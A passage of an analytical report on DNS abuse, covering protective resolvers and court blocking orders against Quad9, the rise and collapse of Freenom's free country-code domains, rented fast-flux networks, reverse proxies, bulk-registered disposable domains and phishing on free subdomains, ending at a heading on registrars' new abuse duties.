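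A protective resolver can still filter encrypted queries that users send to it. AV-Comparatives used DNS over HTTPS wherever the six services offered it, and the services could still block sites. Protection depends on who chooses the resolver. Whether or not queries are encrypted, Quad9 protects a person who has chosen it, but a program with a different hard-coded resolver bypasses it.

Malware can also avoid the DNS altogether, as GameOver Zeus mostly did. In a presentation, ISC (2011) asked whether blocking would teach criminals to do this. Phishers have less freedom because their victims' browsers normally use the resolver that the device or network provides.

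Liu and colleagues found 105 resolvers that returned both the false and the true address for a blocked name, so a user's computer might still connect to the malicious server. Another 28 stopped answering a user after several queries for malicious names, in one case for up to 12 hours. An attacker could use this to cut off a victim's access to the resolver by sending such queries with the victim's address forged as the sender.

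Despite these weaknesses, the 2025 joint government guidance on fast flux, published in New Zealand as NCSC NZ's *Joint Guidance*, urges protective DNS providers to detect and block the technique. Blocking names at the resolver is cheap for an organisation with many users, and Liu and colleagues found that it hardly slowed lookups.

### Who decides what to block

Vixie began his announcement by claiming that most new domain names were malicious. Elliot Noss, who ran a registrar, replied in the comments that this did not match his company's data. Frank Schilling, an investor with thousands of domains, asked who would decide what counted as malicious. Phillip Hallam-Baker answered that users would, by choosing a filtering service they trusted. But Charles Christopher pointed out that few people knew they could change their resolver, and that some internet providers forced customers to use the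 providers' own. In 2015 he added that he expected governments to publish lists and make providers apply them.

Hallam-Baker's reply is convincing for someone who chooses Quad9. It is weaker for customers whose provider filters by default, and it does not apply when a court orders a resolver to block a site its users want to visit.

In 2021 Sony Music won an order from a Hamburg court requiring Quad9 to block a website that linked to allegedly pirated music on another site. A Leipzig court also ruled for Sony on 1 March 2023, and Quad9 (2023) reported that it had to block the site for users worldwide. GFF, a German civil rights group, supported Quad9's appeal.

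In December 2023 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden overturned the Leipzig decision. The Leipzig court had held that a resolver played a central role in making the music available. The Dresden court found that a DNS service did not contribute enough to copyright infringement to be liable to Sony, as law.co.il's *DNS Provider Cleared of Copyright Infringement* (2023) explains. The court also rejected Sony's request to cover unspecified other domains.

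That ruling did not help Quad9 in France. On 13 May 2026, at the request of the broadcaster beIN Sports, a Paris court ordered it to block pirate streams of women's tennis until the season ended on 14 November. Quad9 refused. Van der Sar reports in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Will Leave France After Court Orders Piracy Blocking Penalty* that beIN asked for penalties of up to €580,000 a day, and that the court set €1,000 on 21 October. About 20 similar cases were pending. On 24 November, ten days after the order expired, Quad9 stopped serving users in France.

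Quad9 argued that blocking at a resolver leaves the pirate server running and that anyone can switch to another resolver. The same is true when a resolver blocks a phishing site, but people do not try to get around a block that protects them, whereas people looking for a free tennis match may. Quad9 also argued that it could not reliably tell which users were in France, so a French order would affect people elsewhere. It complained that the court had considered only whether Quad9 could block the sites and had ignored the argument that blocking would not work.

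Quad9's withdrawal relies on the same unreliable location data. It also took malware protection away from every French user, while an imperfect block on the listed sites would have affected far fewer people. Quad9 accepted this because it did not want to concede that a resolver should block content at all. But its own blocklist already requires difficult judgements. Its most-blocked names in 2026 included public cryptocurrency mining pools, which it calls legitimate services often used by malware, and a child-tracking app that some of its sources classify as a tool for stalkers.

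ICANN's security committee recommended in 2025 that anyone who blocks names publish a clear policy and use error codes that reveal the block. Quad9 sent such a code to its French users, but browsers do not display it.

The French blocking list had grown from six domains to 118. Van der Sar reported in *Quad9 Exits France as Expired Piracy Order Lingers at Google and ISPs* that Google's resolver still blocked 22 of them nine days after the order expired. Some of the 22 were subject to other orders, but all six original domains were still blocked. The pirates no longer owned one of the six, which Van der Sar's publication, TorrentFreak, had registered a month earlier for research. The French regulator Arcom did not reply when TorrentFreak asked whether a new owner could have a domain removed from the list.

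## Freenom's free country-code domains and their collapse, 2012 to 2024

For years the Dutch company Freenom gave away domains under five country codes: .tk (Tokelau), .ml (Mali), .ga (Gabon), .cf (Central African Republic) and .gq (Equatorial Guinea). Free domains made it easy for phishers to replace the ones that resolvers blocked. Freenom stopped giving them away in early 2023, and phishing under those country codes soon fell sharply, but phishing worldwide did not.

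### How Freenom made money from free names

In 2000 Joost Zuurbier, who later ran Freenom, visited Tokelau, a group of Pacific atolls with about 1,500 people and three computers. According to *From tiny atolls to digital dominance*, he and the islanders agreed on how to use the income from .tk, which was then inactive. Freenom later signed contracts with the governments of the four African countries.

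According to Domain Incite's *Freenom is back, but no longer free*, Freenom let people use most names free of charge. When a registration expired, or when Freenom suspended a name for abuse, it took the name back and earned advertising money from anyone who still visited. Freenom also sold names under other endings, such as .com, and Krebs on Security (2023) presumed that the free names were meant to attract customers for these.

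According to the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, written for the European Commission, people with free names counted as "users" rather than licensees, so Freenom could take down their names without notice. This left it unusually free to act against criminals, but it had little financial reason to keep them out. Checking new customers would have cost money, and Freenom could earn money from a phishing name after suspending it.

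At one point .tk had more than 40 million names. Gabon's domain, .ga, had about seven million names in 2023, though the country has about 2.3 million people. Domain Incite presumed that most of these names belonged to Freenom, which was using them for advertising.

### Names as disposable as relays

Fast flux made the machines behind a domain name disposable, but the operator still had to protect the name. When names were free, the operator could discard those too. John Levine, a cybercrime expert quoted in *The dark side of tk*, said that criminals would take free names, throw them away and take more.

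Around the end of 2022, phishers were registering Freenom's free domains in bulk. Piscitello's *Case study* found more than 20,000 phishing domains, mostly under .ml, that consisted largely of long numbers in ascending order, such as 10000000000259638.ml. Each name hosted roughly one attack, so blocking or suspending it stopped only that attack. At a dollar each, the names would have cost more than $20,000. Freenom could have caught them with a simple check for names with too many digits.

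Free names suited phishers better than botnet operators, because links and malware already sent out still depended on the old name. Defenders could also block every domain under an ending such as .gq, but this hurt legitimate users too. One person who had paid for a .gq name commented on Krebs on Security that some email providers would not deliver his messages even to the spam folder.

### How much phishing used the five endings

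Researchers usually measure domain abuse by counting the domain names on blocklists. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* combined several lists for the second quarter of 2021 and found 49,491 phishing domains under Freenom's five country-code domains, more than half as many as under .com. All five were among the ten top-level domains with the most phishing domains.

Relative to their size, however, the free endings had fewer phishing domains than some paid ones. The study found roughly 18 to 32 per 10,000 names, compared with 48 under .top and 52 under .xyz, where a name cost about a dollar. But Freenom's totals probably included millions of names it was keeping for advertising, so the rate among names customers were using was higher.

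*Phishing Landscape 2023*, by the phishing-tracking consultancy Interisle, used about six million reports from four blocklist providers and removed duplicates. From May 2022 to April 2023, Freenom's country-code endings accounted for 8% of the world's domain names and 14% of its phishing domains. Interisle also reports 223,000 Freenom phishing domains from its previous annual study and calls that 14% of the total. This cannot be right if both figures cover the same year, because 223,000 is 26% of the 853,987 phishing domains Interisle counted.

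Interisle classed 67% of the .ml phishing domains as registered for phishing and the rest as legitimate domains that criminals had taken over. For .top, it classed 97% as registered for phishing. So many takeovers under .ml would be odd, because criminals could register .ml domains for free. Researchers rely partly on registration dates to tell the two kinds apart, and Freenom did not publish them, so Interisle may have misclassified many domains registered for phishing as legitimate ones that had been taken over.

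The abuse extended beyond phishing. Spamhaus' *Troubles in Tokelau, malfeasance in Mali… what's happening with Freenom?* (2023) reports that Freenom's domain endings had been in Spamhaus' top ten for abuse since it began publishing such rankings, which also cover spam and malware.

### Freenom's defence

Freenom's main defence was that it had given Meta, the owner of Facebook, a tool to shut down abusive domains, and that Meta had never used it. The trade reporter Kevin Murphy writes in *Freenom settles $500 million Meta lawsuit and will exit domain business* (2024) that Freenom also claimed many of the domains Meta complained about were already offline when Meta sued. The companies settled before a court could test either claim.

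There is some indirect evidence that Freenom's removal tool worked. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains imitating the Russian retailer OZON, nearly half of them under .tk, appeared on blocklists a median of 1.3 days after registration. They suggested that cheap domain endings may have backfired on these phishers, because companies like Freenom let others remove a name immediately. But they measured how quickly blocklists detected the names and did not test whether the tool was the reason.

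Spamhaus objected that the tool shifted the burden of the clean-up from Freenom to the people receiving the abuse. The tool also took no action against the customers responsible. Meta alleged that Freenom kept giving new names to people after receiving complaints about them. If that was true, even a very fast tool would have achieved little, because users could replace each cancelled name for free.

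### The end of free registrations

When Meta sued Freenom, one of the company's investors had already taken it to court in Amsterdam. In October 2022, the court appointed a supervisory director to Freenom's board after finding that the company had repeatedly broken reporting rules. The court published the decision in late December.

Meta filed its lawsuit in California the same month and asked the court to keep it secret. The court refused, so Meta withdrew the case and filed it again on 3 March 2023. Meta accused Freenom of cybersquatting, which means profiting from domain names, such as faceb00k.ga, that imitate someone else's trademark. It claimed $100,000 for each of 5,000 violations, or $500 million in all.

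By then Freenom had stopped accepting registrations. Domain Incite dates the halt to 1 January 2023 at the latest, while Spamhaus' *Domain registries* (2023) found forum complaints about it from 26 January. Freenom blamed "technical issues" on its website.

The African governments then began to leave Freenom. Gabon took back .ga in June 2023, complaining that abuse had damaged the country's image, and Mali took back .ml in July when a ten-year contract ended. Tokelau asked the operator of New Zealand's .nz to help recover .tk. Tokelau's officials said they received very little money from Freenom.

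ICANN could not take the country-code domains away from Freenom for tolerating phishing, because the rules for those domains are set locally. It was up to the governments and Tokelau's telephone company to replace Freenom. ICANN's contract was with OpenTLD, the Freenom company that sold names under generic domains such as .com, and OpenTLD managed only 16,521 of those names in July 2023.

ICANN suspended OpenTLD for 90 days in 2015 over cybersquatting and sent it three breach notices in September and October 2023. Customers, including the organisers of the Paris Olympics, had been unable to renew domains or move them to other registrars. OpenTLD did not resolve the complaints, and ICANN ended its accreditation on 25 November. As with EstDomains, the grounds were unrelated to customers' phishing. The generic domain names moved to the French registrar Gandi, but Freenom kept .tk, .cf and .gq.

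On 12 February 2024 Freenom announced that it had settled with Meta for an undisclosed sum and had "independently decided to exit the domain name business". It said it would treat Meta as a trusted notifier, giving Meta's complaints priority, while it wound the business down.

### What happened to the names

Most of the names disappeared without a review of who was using them. Gabon's agency disabled .ga names and told owners to ask their registrars to reactivate them. The number of .ga names with a website fell from 5.3 million in May 2023 to 2,601 in August, according to Netcraft's *Impact of Freenom halting registrations on cybercrime* (2023). Freenom had not given Gabon the data on these domains. During the handover, strangers could register names that already had legitimate owners, and speculators bought short ones. At least 822 .ga names soon pointed to a company that fills unused domains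 with advertising, and one of them led visitors to a cryptocurrency scam.

Freenom's own shutdown was larger, taking nearly all the remaining names offline between 8 and 10 February 2024, days before the announcement. Netcraft's *Cloudflare loses 22% of its domains in Freenom .tk shutdown* (2024) counted 12.6 million offline domains under .tk, .cf and .gq, or 98.7% of those that had worked a month earlier. Some owners got their domains back by having Freenom mark them as paid. Few popular sites were affected, since only 57 .tk domains had a site among Netcraft's top million, but people with small personal sites lost them without warning.

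### The lawsuit and the halt

gHacks' *Number of new country code phishing domains dropped significantly thanks to Meta* reports about 66,000 new country-code phishing domains in December 2022, the month Meta first sued, and 72,000 in January. The number fell below 20,000 in February and to about 12,000 in April. The lawsuit alone evidently did not scare phishers away. They left when the halt in registrations kept them from getting new names, after a short delay in which they probably used up the ones they had.

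The lawsuit may still have caused the halt. The timing fits, but it fits the Amsterdam decision almost as well, and Interisle thought both had contributed. Freenom never confirmed either explanation.

Meta's earlier case against Namecheap, a large registrar, suggests that a lawsuit can reduce phishing even if the registrar stays open. New phishing domains at Namecheap fell by more than half in the quarter after the companies settled in April 2022 (Krebs on Security, 2023). However, this is only one quarter of data, and phishers often move between registrars for other reasons.

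Phishing also declined under some endings that Freenom did not run. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Trends May July 2023* (2023) reports falls of 64% under .us, 39% under .ru and 23% under .cn. Freenom's share of country-code phishing domains is therefore better evidence than the raw count, because a decline across all country endings would not have changed it. That share fell from over 60% in November 2022 to under 15% by the end of April 2023.

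The mass shutdown in 2024 also reduced the number of malicious web addresses that Netcraft was blocking under .tk, .cf and .gq, which fell by 86.9% between December and March. Freenom had accepted no registrations for a year, so these addresses must have been on older domains, and some were probably on hacked websites.

### Where the phishers went

In the first quarter of 2023, generic endings rose from 61% to 71% of the abused domains that Spamhaus tracked. This could have happened without phishers switching to generic endings, because the share would have risen as much if abuse under country endings had fallen by a little over a third and nothing else had changed. Spamhaus's list of the most abused generic endings was better evidence of a switch, because popular registrars had heavily discounted domains under almost all the new entries.

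Interisle's annual counts show that phishers found replacements.

| Twelve months ending | Phishing attacks | Domain names used for phishing | Attacks at subdomain services |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 1.12 million | 854,000 | 143,506 |
| April 2023 | 1.85 million | 1.12 million | 302,086 |
| April 2024 | Just under 1.9 million | Just over 1.1 million | Over 450,000 |

The number of phishing domains hardly changed after Freenom closed, but they were under different endings. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) found that 42% were under new generic endings, those introduced since 2014, such as .top and .xyz, up from 25% the year before. By these figures, the new endings gained about 180,000 phishing domains, slightly more than the roughly 157,000 under Freenom's endings the previous year. The similarity of the two numbers makes it likely that the same criminals moved, though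 it doesn't prove it.

Subdomain services, which let customers set up a site under a name the provider owns, were the nearest free substitute. Attacks using these services more than doubled in the year to April 2023 and rose by about half in the following year. This growth is weaker evidence of displacement, because the faster rise came while Freenom was open for most of the year.

The end of free names probably added too little cost to make cybercrime less profitable, although Spamhaus had hoped it would. At a dollar each, 157,000 replacement names would have cost the world's phishers a total of $157,000 a year. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted nearly two million attacks in the year to April 2025.

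Larger price differences do seem to matter. Nosyk and colleagues compared phishing registrations across registrars and top-level domains between August 2023 and January 2024, after Freenom had closed. Each one-dollar reduction in price was associated with 49% more malicious domains. If that relationship held over a wider range, a name five dollars cheaper would attract about seven times as many. This is a correlation, and cheap sellers may also be careless in other ways, but the model controlled for many of these.

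When China's registry raised its minimum price from 12–15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements for buyers, spammers switched to other domain endings. The higher price may not have been the only reason. Checks on buyers can also work. In the European Commission's data for the second quarter of 2021, researchers identified only 15 names that criminals had registered under Denmark's .dk, where the registry verifies identities and a name cost $9 or $10.

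Freenom returned in July 2026, selling names under .tk, .cf and .gq from €8.22 a year. Domain Incite found that facebooklogin.tk appeared to be available. A phisher could easily buy that name, but 20,000 numbered names would now cost about €164,000.

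## Rented fast flux, reverse proxies and disposable domains, 2014 to 2026

A phisher who can replace a domain name for a dollar has little reason to pay someone to keep the old one working, but botnet operators have a reason to, because their malware contains the name. In 2024 researchers at Bitsight, a company that tracks infected computers, found the command servers of Smoke Loader, malware that had once used the Avalanche network, behind a double-flux network shared by several criminal groups.

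### The network behind Smoke Loader

Bitsight's researchers began with a few known domains. They searched historical DNS records for other domains on the same name servers, then for the IP addresses behind those domains, then for further domains at those addresses, and so on. This method reveals the whole network only if the customers share relays and name servers, so Bitsight would have missed any customer with a private set.

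Over the year they found 193 domains, 42 of which supplied the name servers for the rest. The domains used 2,960 IP addresses in 73 countries, including 831 in Mexico. Each domain used 151 addresses on average, and the busiest used 1,582. Telecommunications companies held 94% of the addresses whose holders Bitsight could identify, which suggests home connections. One address belonged to a financial organisation, which relayed traffic for 17 criminal domains for eleven weeks, probably without knowing it.

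Home internet providers reassign addresses, so the 2,960 addresses may have belonged to far fewer machines. The network was also small by older standards. Nazario counted about 3,000 fast-flux addresses a day in 2008, while Bitsight found about that many in a year, though it was watching only one service.

Bitsight could identify the purpose of 87 domains. Of these, 44 were used to control malware, 27 to distribute it and 16 to host websites, including shops for stolen card data and a phishing site aimed at owners of a cryptocurrency wallet. Bitsight found the network through malware, so these figures may overstate malware's share of the business.

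Sellers who dealt with buyers by private message charged $200 to $700 a month. Bitsight also found nearly 1,200 posts about fast flux on criminal forums between 2007 and 2024, three-quarters of them from 2021 onwards. The recent posts show that people were still selling the technique, but a few sellers can produce many posts by repeating their advertisements.

### Ten years of Dark Cloud

Every relay that Bitsight tested presented the same encryption certificate. That certificate and some of the domains led the researchers to a botnet known as Dark Cloud or SandiFlux, which they date to at least 2016. It is probably older, because RiskAnalytics' *Fast Flux, Double Flux and the Dark Cloud* reports that the company noticed Dark Cloud in July 2014, when the botnet's domains returned ten addresses at a time with a TTL under 150 seconds. Parts of the botnet already used double flux, and criminals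 were selling it as bulletproof hosting.

In *Fast Flux Service Network Detection via Data Mining on Passive DNS Traffic*, Lombardo, Saeli and colleagues (2018) treat Dark Cloud and SandiFlux as two networks that merged. They repeatedly looked up 55 fast-flux domains in March and April 2018. At first, Dark Cloud's domains used 1,276 IP addresses, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, while SandiFlux's used 1,831, mostly in Romania and Bulgaria, and the two sets did not overlap. On 26 March, the Dark Cloud domains moved to SandiFlux's machines. The card shops kept their domain names, so customers could keep using the same links.

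One SandiFlux customer, the group behind the GandCrab ransomware, combined fast flux with a .bit domain. No registrar could suspend the domain, and the relays hid the server's address.

Katz (2021), in *Digging Deeper*, analysed a fast-flux network that Akamai had observed in 2017. It had more than 14,000 addresses, and about three-quarters of them changed from one week to the next. Some of the addresses listed in the DNS for the part of the network that controlled malware were fake. They included addresses belonging to large American companies and military organisations, as well as private addresses that work only inside a local network. Katz suspected that the operators had listed these to benefit from the owners' good reputation.

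Lombardo and colleagues offered a different explanation for the fake addresses they found, which was that the Nymaim malware decoded each one to get a real address. They linked its 7,640 fake addresses to the network Akamai had studied. Their explanation fits the private addresses better, since those have no reputation to exploit. Under either explanation, a defender who blocked every address in the DNS answers would have blocked innocent companies without blocking Nymaim's real relays.

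### Finding fast flux in a company's own traffic

Holz and colleagues looked up each suspicious domain themselves, which an operator who runs the domain's name servers can notice. Lombardo and colleagues avoided this by analysing the lookups that a company's staff and computers were already making, a method called passive DNS.

Their program first discards well-known names and answers with a TTL above 30 minutes. It then scores the remaining domains on ten measures. Among those that need no history, the one with the most weight starts from a simple ratio:

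dispersion = (number of networks − 1) ÷ number of addresses.

Dark Cloud's 1,276 addresses were in 221 networks, which gives a dispersion of (221 − 1) ÷ 1,276, or 0.17. National Geographic's Italian website used 2,589 addresses, all in one network, so its dispersion was zero. A rule based on the number of addresses would have ranked the magazine's site as more suspicious than the botnet. The program then adjusts the dispersion for the number of networks that each kind of service typically uses, which raises Dark Cloud to the maximum of 1 and leaves the magazine's site at zero.

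The researchers tested the program on a month of traffic from a company whose 391 machines looked up 1.3 million different names. They added recorded traffic for 47 fast-flux domains from nine malware campaigns. The program found all 47 and wrongly flagged four other names. A company could easily check four false alarms a month, but few companies of that size would have 47 real cases in a month, so a much larger share of their alerts would be false. An operator could also evade the program by setting a TTL of 31 minutes, but would then replace dead relays more slowly.

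Passive DNS also helps defenders who already know part of a network. On 5 February 2025, Bitsight found a phishing domain aimed at the same cryptocurrency wallet, two days after the domain was registered, because it used relays that Bitsight was watching.

### The joint warning of 2025

In April 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand published a warning about fast flux, which IC3 distributed. They named two ransomware operations that had used the technique, Hive and Nefilim, and the Russian state hacking group Gamaredon, which mainly attacks Ukraine and uses fast flux to get around blocks on IP addresses.

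The agencies also quoted hosting companies that sell the technique. One told customers they could add a "dummy server interface" from a control panel. Complaints and Spamhaus listings would then target the dummy, while the customer's own server stayed off the blocklists. Another offered to change name servers automatically and give each customer a separate pool of addresses. Separate pools would also defeat the method Bitsight used.

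To detect fast flux, the agencies advised combining several signs, such as short TTLs, many addresses and inconsistent locations, and exempting known content delivery networks. They warned organisations not to assume that their protective DNS service blocked fast flux.

The advisory gave no estimate of how common fast flux was, and its named cases came from security companies' reports. One report it cited, from 2024, concerned Gamaredon, the best-known fast-flux user in the advisory. Gamaredon had also begun to deliver malware through a commercial Cloudflare service, which relays visitors to a server without revealing the server's address.

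### Relays from a legitimate company

Such a relay is called a reverse proxy. It receives requests from a site's visitors, fetches each page from the real server and passes it on, as a flux agent does. The site's owner signs up with the proxy company and points the domain to it, so anyone who looks up the domain gets the company's address. Honest owners use proxies to make their sites faster and to survive floods of junk traffic.

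A criminal who puts a site behind a reverse proxy such as Cloudflare's gets fast relays that stay on overnight. The relays also share addresses with many legitimate sites, so defenders can't block those addresses without blocking the other sites too. Cloudflare's basic service is free. But the criminal depends on one company, which knows where the server is, can drop the customer and must obey court orders, whereas the owner of a hijacked computer in a fast-flux network can remove only one relay.

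Phishers seem to accept that risk. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, linked more than 140,000 phishing sites in one year to Sniper Dz, a service that gives phishers ready-made pages and can place them behind a public proxy server. The service is free, perhaps because its operators also collect the stolen passwords. NCC-CSIRT (2025), the security team of Nigeria's telecommunications regulator, warned of another phishing service that had operated for years on Google Cloud and Cloudflare, using expired domains and showing Google harmless pages.

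Some criminals use a delivery network of their own. Interisle (2026) describes FUNNULL, which carries investment scams and illegal gambling sites for gangs in Southeast Asia. American victims of scam sites linked to it have reported losses of more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each. When the United States imposed sanctions on FUNNULL in May 2025, the FBI published more than 332,000 domain names it had found on the network. Only 56.6% of them ever appeared on the blocklists Interisle monitored.

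### Names bought by the thousand

FUNNULL bought many of its domain names in numbered series. It registered much of the sequence from 00001 to 99999 under .loan, with gaps because it was spreading the numbers across several top-level domains and registrars. It registered thousands more .loan names after the sanctions, some through American registrars.

Customers registered 85 million generic domain names in 2025, and blocklists had flagged 8.5 million of them, or 10%, by 18 May 2026. Interisle thinks criminals may have bought 20%. It first adds the names that blocklists will probably catch later in 2026, for a total of 10.1 million. It then adds two names for every three in that total, which makes 16.8 million, because ICANN researchers had found about that many unlisted names in the same batches as listed ones. The 10% is a count of listed names, including any listed by mistake. The 20%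 also assumes that a pattern from early 2025 held all year and that the unlisted names in a batch belonged to the same criminals as the listed ones. *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure*, an August 2026 article by Campling, notes that the scale is still contested.

Interisle classes 88% of the blocklisted names as bulk purchases. It counts a batch when at least ten blocklisted names were registered at one registrar, each within ten minutes of the last. At a busy registrar, this rule could group names bought by unrelated customers. Dynadot sold just over a million blocklisted names in 2025, or one every 31 seconds on average, so a ten-minute gap would be unusual there even if every name had a different buyer. Interisle reports that the names in a batch usually also share name servers and a spelling pattern, which makes large errors less likely. The rule also misses batches of fewer than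 ten names and purchases spaced more than ten minutes apart.

In the largest batch, someone registered 10,848 meaningless .bond names through the Japanese registrar GMO on 25 November 2025. This took a little over five hours, at about 34 names a minute. GMO was selling .bond names for about $0.75 at the time, so the batch would have cost roughly $8,000. Names with some other endings cost as little as $0.49. At that price, a phisher could buy about 400 names for $200, the lowest monthly price that Bitsight found for the privately sold fast-flux services.

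Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026) cover all domain endings and count names that appeared in malware, phishing or spam attacks.

| Study | Domain names used in attacks | Bought in bulk | Bulk share | Subdomains on shared platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nearly 5 million | Over 1.5 million | About 30% | Over 500,000 |
| 2024 | 8.6 million | 2.6 million | 30% | Nearly 1.2 million |
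| 2025 | 19.5 million | 7.3 million | 37% | About 660,000, from the rise reported in 2026 |
| 2026 | Nearly 24 million | 11 million | 46% | Over 1.1 million |

Part of the growth could come from blocklist providers detecting more domains. That alone would not explain why the share of domains registered in bulk rose, unless the providers had become especially good at finding batches.

### How long a disposable name lasts

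Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 phishing links every 30 minutes once they appeared in the Anti-Phishing Working Group's database. The sites survived for a median of 5.46 hours and a mean of 54 hours. Pages impersonating the US Postal Service lasted a median of 1.76 hours. In 2007, Moore and Clayton had found medians of 20 hours for ordinary phishing sites and 111 hours for fast-flux domains. The studies counted differently, but most phishers now evidently manage with sites that disappear within a day.

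In 67% of cases the site disappeared because its name stopped resolving. The error doesn't show whether a registrar suspended the name, a platform removed a subdomain, or the phisher abandoned it.

Domain names last much longer if nobody reports them or acts on the reports. Of 76,892 blocklisted .loan names, only 7.2% left the DNS in their first year. Interisle found another 31,774 that apparently belonged to the same buyers, all still in the DNS in September 2025. Most of these names therefore needed no protection from suspension. Their owners replaced them because filters had started blocking them or because the scam was over. Hardly anyone renewed them, and .loan's renewal rate fell to 4.6%.

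Registries can act quickly on individual reports. Identity Digital, a large registry company, suspended 8,922 names in three months, about 70% of them within 24 hours of a report, according to its *Anti-Abuse Report Q3 2026* (2026). But these figures cover only the names it suspended. Under .pink, a top-level domain it runs, Interisle found that 16.3% of the blocklisted names had left the DNS by September 2025.

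Buyers also keep names unused for a while, because filters treat new ones as suspicious. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined 1.52 million names that security tools first flagged between January and May 2026. Those registered by attackers had a median age of 60 days when flagged, and only 7.4% of them were flagged within a day of registration. A resolver that blocked all names less than a day old would have stopped few of these attacks, unless the attackers had already used the names undetected.

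Criminals who discard their domains often keep the same servers, so defenders can also find them through their hosting. *MANTIS* (2025), a detection system from Palo Alto Networks, monitors hosting that has served malicious sites before and classifies the new domains that appear there. It found about 19,000 new malicious domains a day, some of them weeks before popular blocklists did, and 99.7% of the domains it flagged were malicious. A reverse proxy makes this harder because DNS then returns the proxy's address, which thousands of legitimate sites may share.

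### Pages that a registrar cannot suspend

Phishers can also avoid registering a domain by using a free subdomain on a platform such as Cloudflare Pages, Google's Firebase or GitHub Pages. Mohamed Hamed's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not* (CircleID, December 2026) gives the example of a fake bank page at secure-login-update.pages.dev. The registered domain, pages.dev, belongs to Cloudflare. Its registrar could remove the fake page only by suspending every site under pages.dev, so a complaint to the registrar is useless. Cloudflare can delete only that page, but the phisher can then open another free account.

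Hamed, who founded the security company PhishEye, counted 29,300 phishing indicators (web links, domain names and IP addresses) that first appeared between 15 July and 20 October 2026. Most came from public lists, and his company found others in the public logs of new encryption certificates. Of the 29,300 indicators, 9,169 (31.3%) were on shared platforms. Another 67.3% were on domains that phishers had either registered or hacked, though the data did not show which, and 1.4% used a bare IP address. Google accounted for 38.8% of the platform cases, Cloudflare for 25.7% and Vercel for 11.4%. Together with GitHub, these companies accounted for 83% of the platform cases.

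The count is recent and its method is clear, but it measures indicators rather than attacks. A phisher who opens fifty free accounts for one campaign could appear fifty times. Public lists also miss unreported attacks. Even so, 31% is too large a share to be a quirk of one company's data, and Interisle's count of more than a million subdomains also shows that the practice is common. That count rose 67% in the latest year but only returned to about its 2024 level. For phishing alone, *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) attributes an earlier dip mostly to a decline on Google's Blogspot.

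Strutt and Piscitello also explain why attackers use platforms' subdomains. Companies' filters often trust a name like windows.net and everything under it, and the platform supplies a valid encryption certificate. Some platforms offer AI tools that can closely copy a bank's login page. Developer platforms also find it hard to spot disguised malicious code.

SentinelLABS's *FreeDrain Unmasked* describes a gang that put pages on more than 38,000 free subdomains and made them rank high in searches for cryptocurrency wallets. Visitors who clicked through reached fake wallet pages, hosted on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, that stole the phrases used to unlock their accounts.

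Counts of malicious domains barely reflect such campaigns. Interisle's totals for registrars and domain endings include a platform's domain only once, however many phishing pages are under it, according to its *Research Methodology*. A resolver can still block a single subdomain, such as secure-login-update.pages.dev, without affecting the rest of pages.dev. This does not work for Google Sites, where many users' pages share the name sites.google.com and differ only in the URL path, which a resolver never receives.

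| Method | Typical cost | What it hides | Who can cut it off | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented fast flux | $200 to $700 a month | The server, and with double flux the name servers too | Registrar, registry; resolver operators for their own users | Median of 111 hours for phishing domains in 2007; no comparable recent figure |
| Commercial reverse proxy | Free for basic service | The server | Proxy company, registrar, registry; the host once someone identifies it | Minutes once the company decides; no public measurement of how long it takes to decide |
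| Disposable domain | $0.49 to a few dollars per name | The buyer, if the registrar does not check; not the server | Host, registrar, registry | 70% of Identity Digital's suspensions within 24 hours, but most blocklisted .loan names lasted a year |
| Free subdomain | Free | The user's identity, behind an easily replaced account | The platform | Minutes once the platform decides; median of 5.5 hours for phishing links of all kinds in Lee and colleagues' data |

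Criminals can combine these methods, for example by putting a disposable domain behind a free proxy. A botnet operator has more reason to pay for fast flux, because a proxy company or platform that discovers a command server can close the account.

### Should a proxy company drop its criminal customers?

Cloudflare accepts a duty to remove abusive pages that it hosts. For sites it only relays, it generally forwards complaints to the hosting company and the site's owner, and it may put a warning in front of a phishing page. It argues that only the host can delete the material, which would stay online if Cloudflare dropped the customer. In August 2022 it also compared its protection against attacks to a telephone service, which does not cut people off for saying offensive things.

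In *Too big to care?*, published in July 2024, Spamhaus accused Cloudflare of letting criminals, including sellers of bulletproof hosting, hide behind its services. Spamhaus had 1,201 unresolved blocklist entries for the company, and about 10% of the names on its domain blocklist used Cloudflare. The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cloudflare says it handles about a fifth of all websites. The unresolved entries are more damaging, because Spamhaus considered each one a case that was still open.

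The email consultancy Word to the Wise had earlier rejected the distinction between hosting and relaying, arguing that if malware reaches a victim from Cloudflare's address, it doesn't matter that the file is on somebody else's machine. The harm is the same either way, but the distinction still matters because a host can delete the file and preserve evidence about who put it there, while a proxy company can only stop delivering it.

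The comparison with a telephone company works better for offensive opinions than for phishing. People disagree about which opinions deserve protection, and a proxy company that dropped every site someone complained about would leave unpopular speakers open to attack. But hardly anyone defends a fake bank page or a botnet's command server. The company could still make mistakes, particularly when an attacker has broken into an honest owner's site, so it would need to check complaints and give owners a quick way to appeal.

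Forwarding complaints is reasonable when the host is honest, but with a bulletproof host it achieves little and can tip off the criminal. Dropping the customer would do more than Cloudflare implies. If Cloudflare also ran the domain's name servers, the name would stop resolving until the criminal arranged new ones through the registrar. The new records would reveal the real server's address unless the criminal found another proxy.

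## Registrars' duty to act on abuse, 2024 to 2026

Amendments to ICANN's contracts with registrars of generic domain names took effect on 5 April 2024. A registrar that receives a well-evidenced report of abuse now has to stop the abuse, or at least disrupt it, and can no longer just forward the report to the customer. About fifteen years earlier, during ICANN's fast-flux inquiry, Richard Clayton had asked for a rule on when registrars should suspend names. Registrars now have less freedom than Cloudflare, which largely decides for itself what to do about complaints against sites it only relays.

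### What the contracts require

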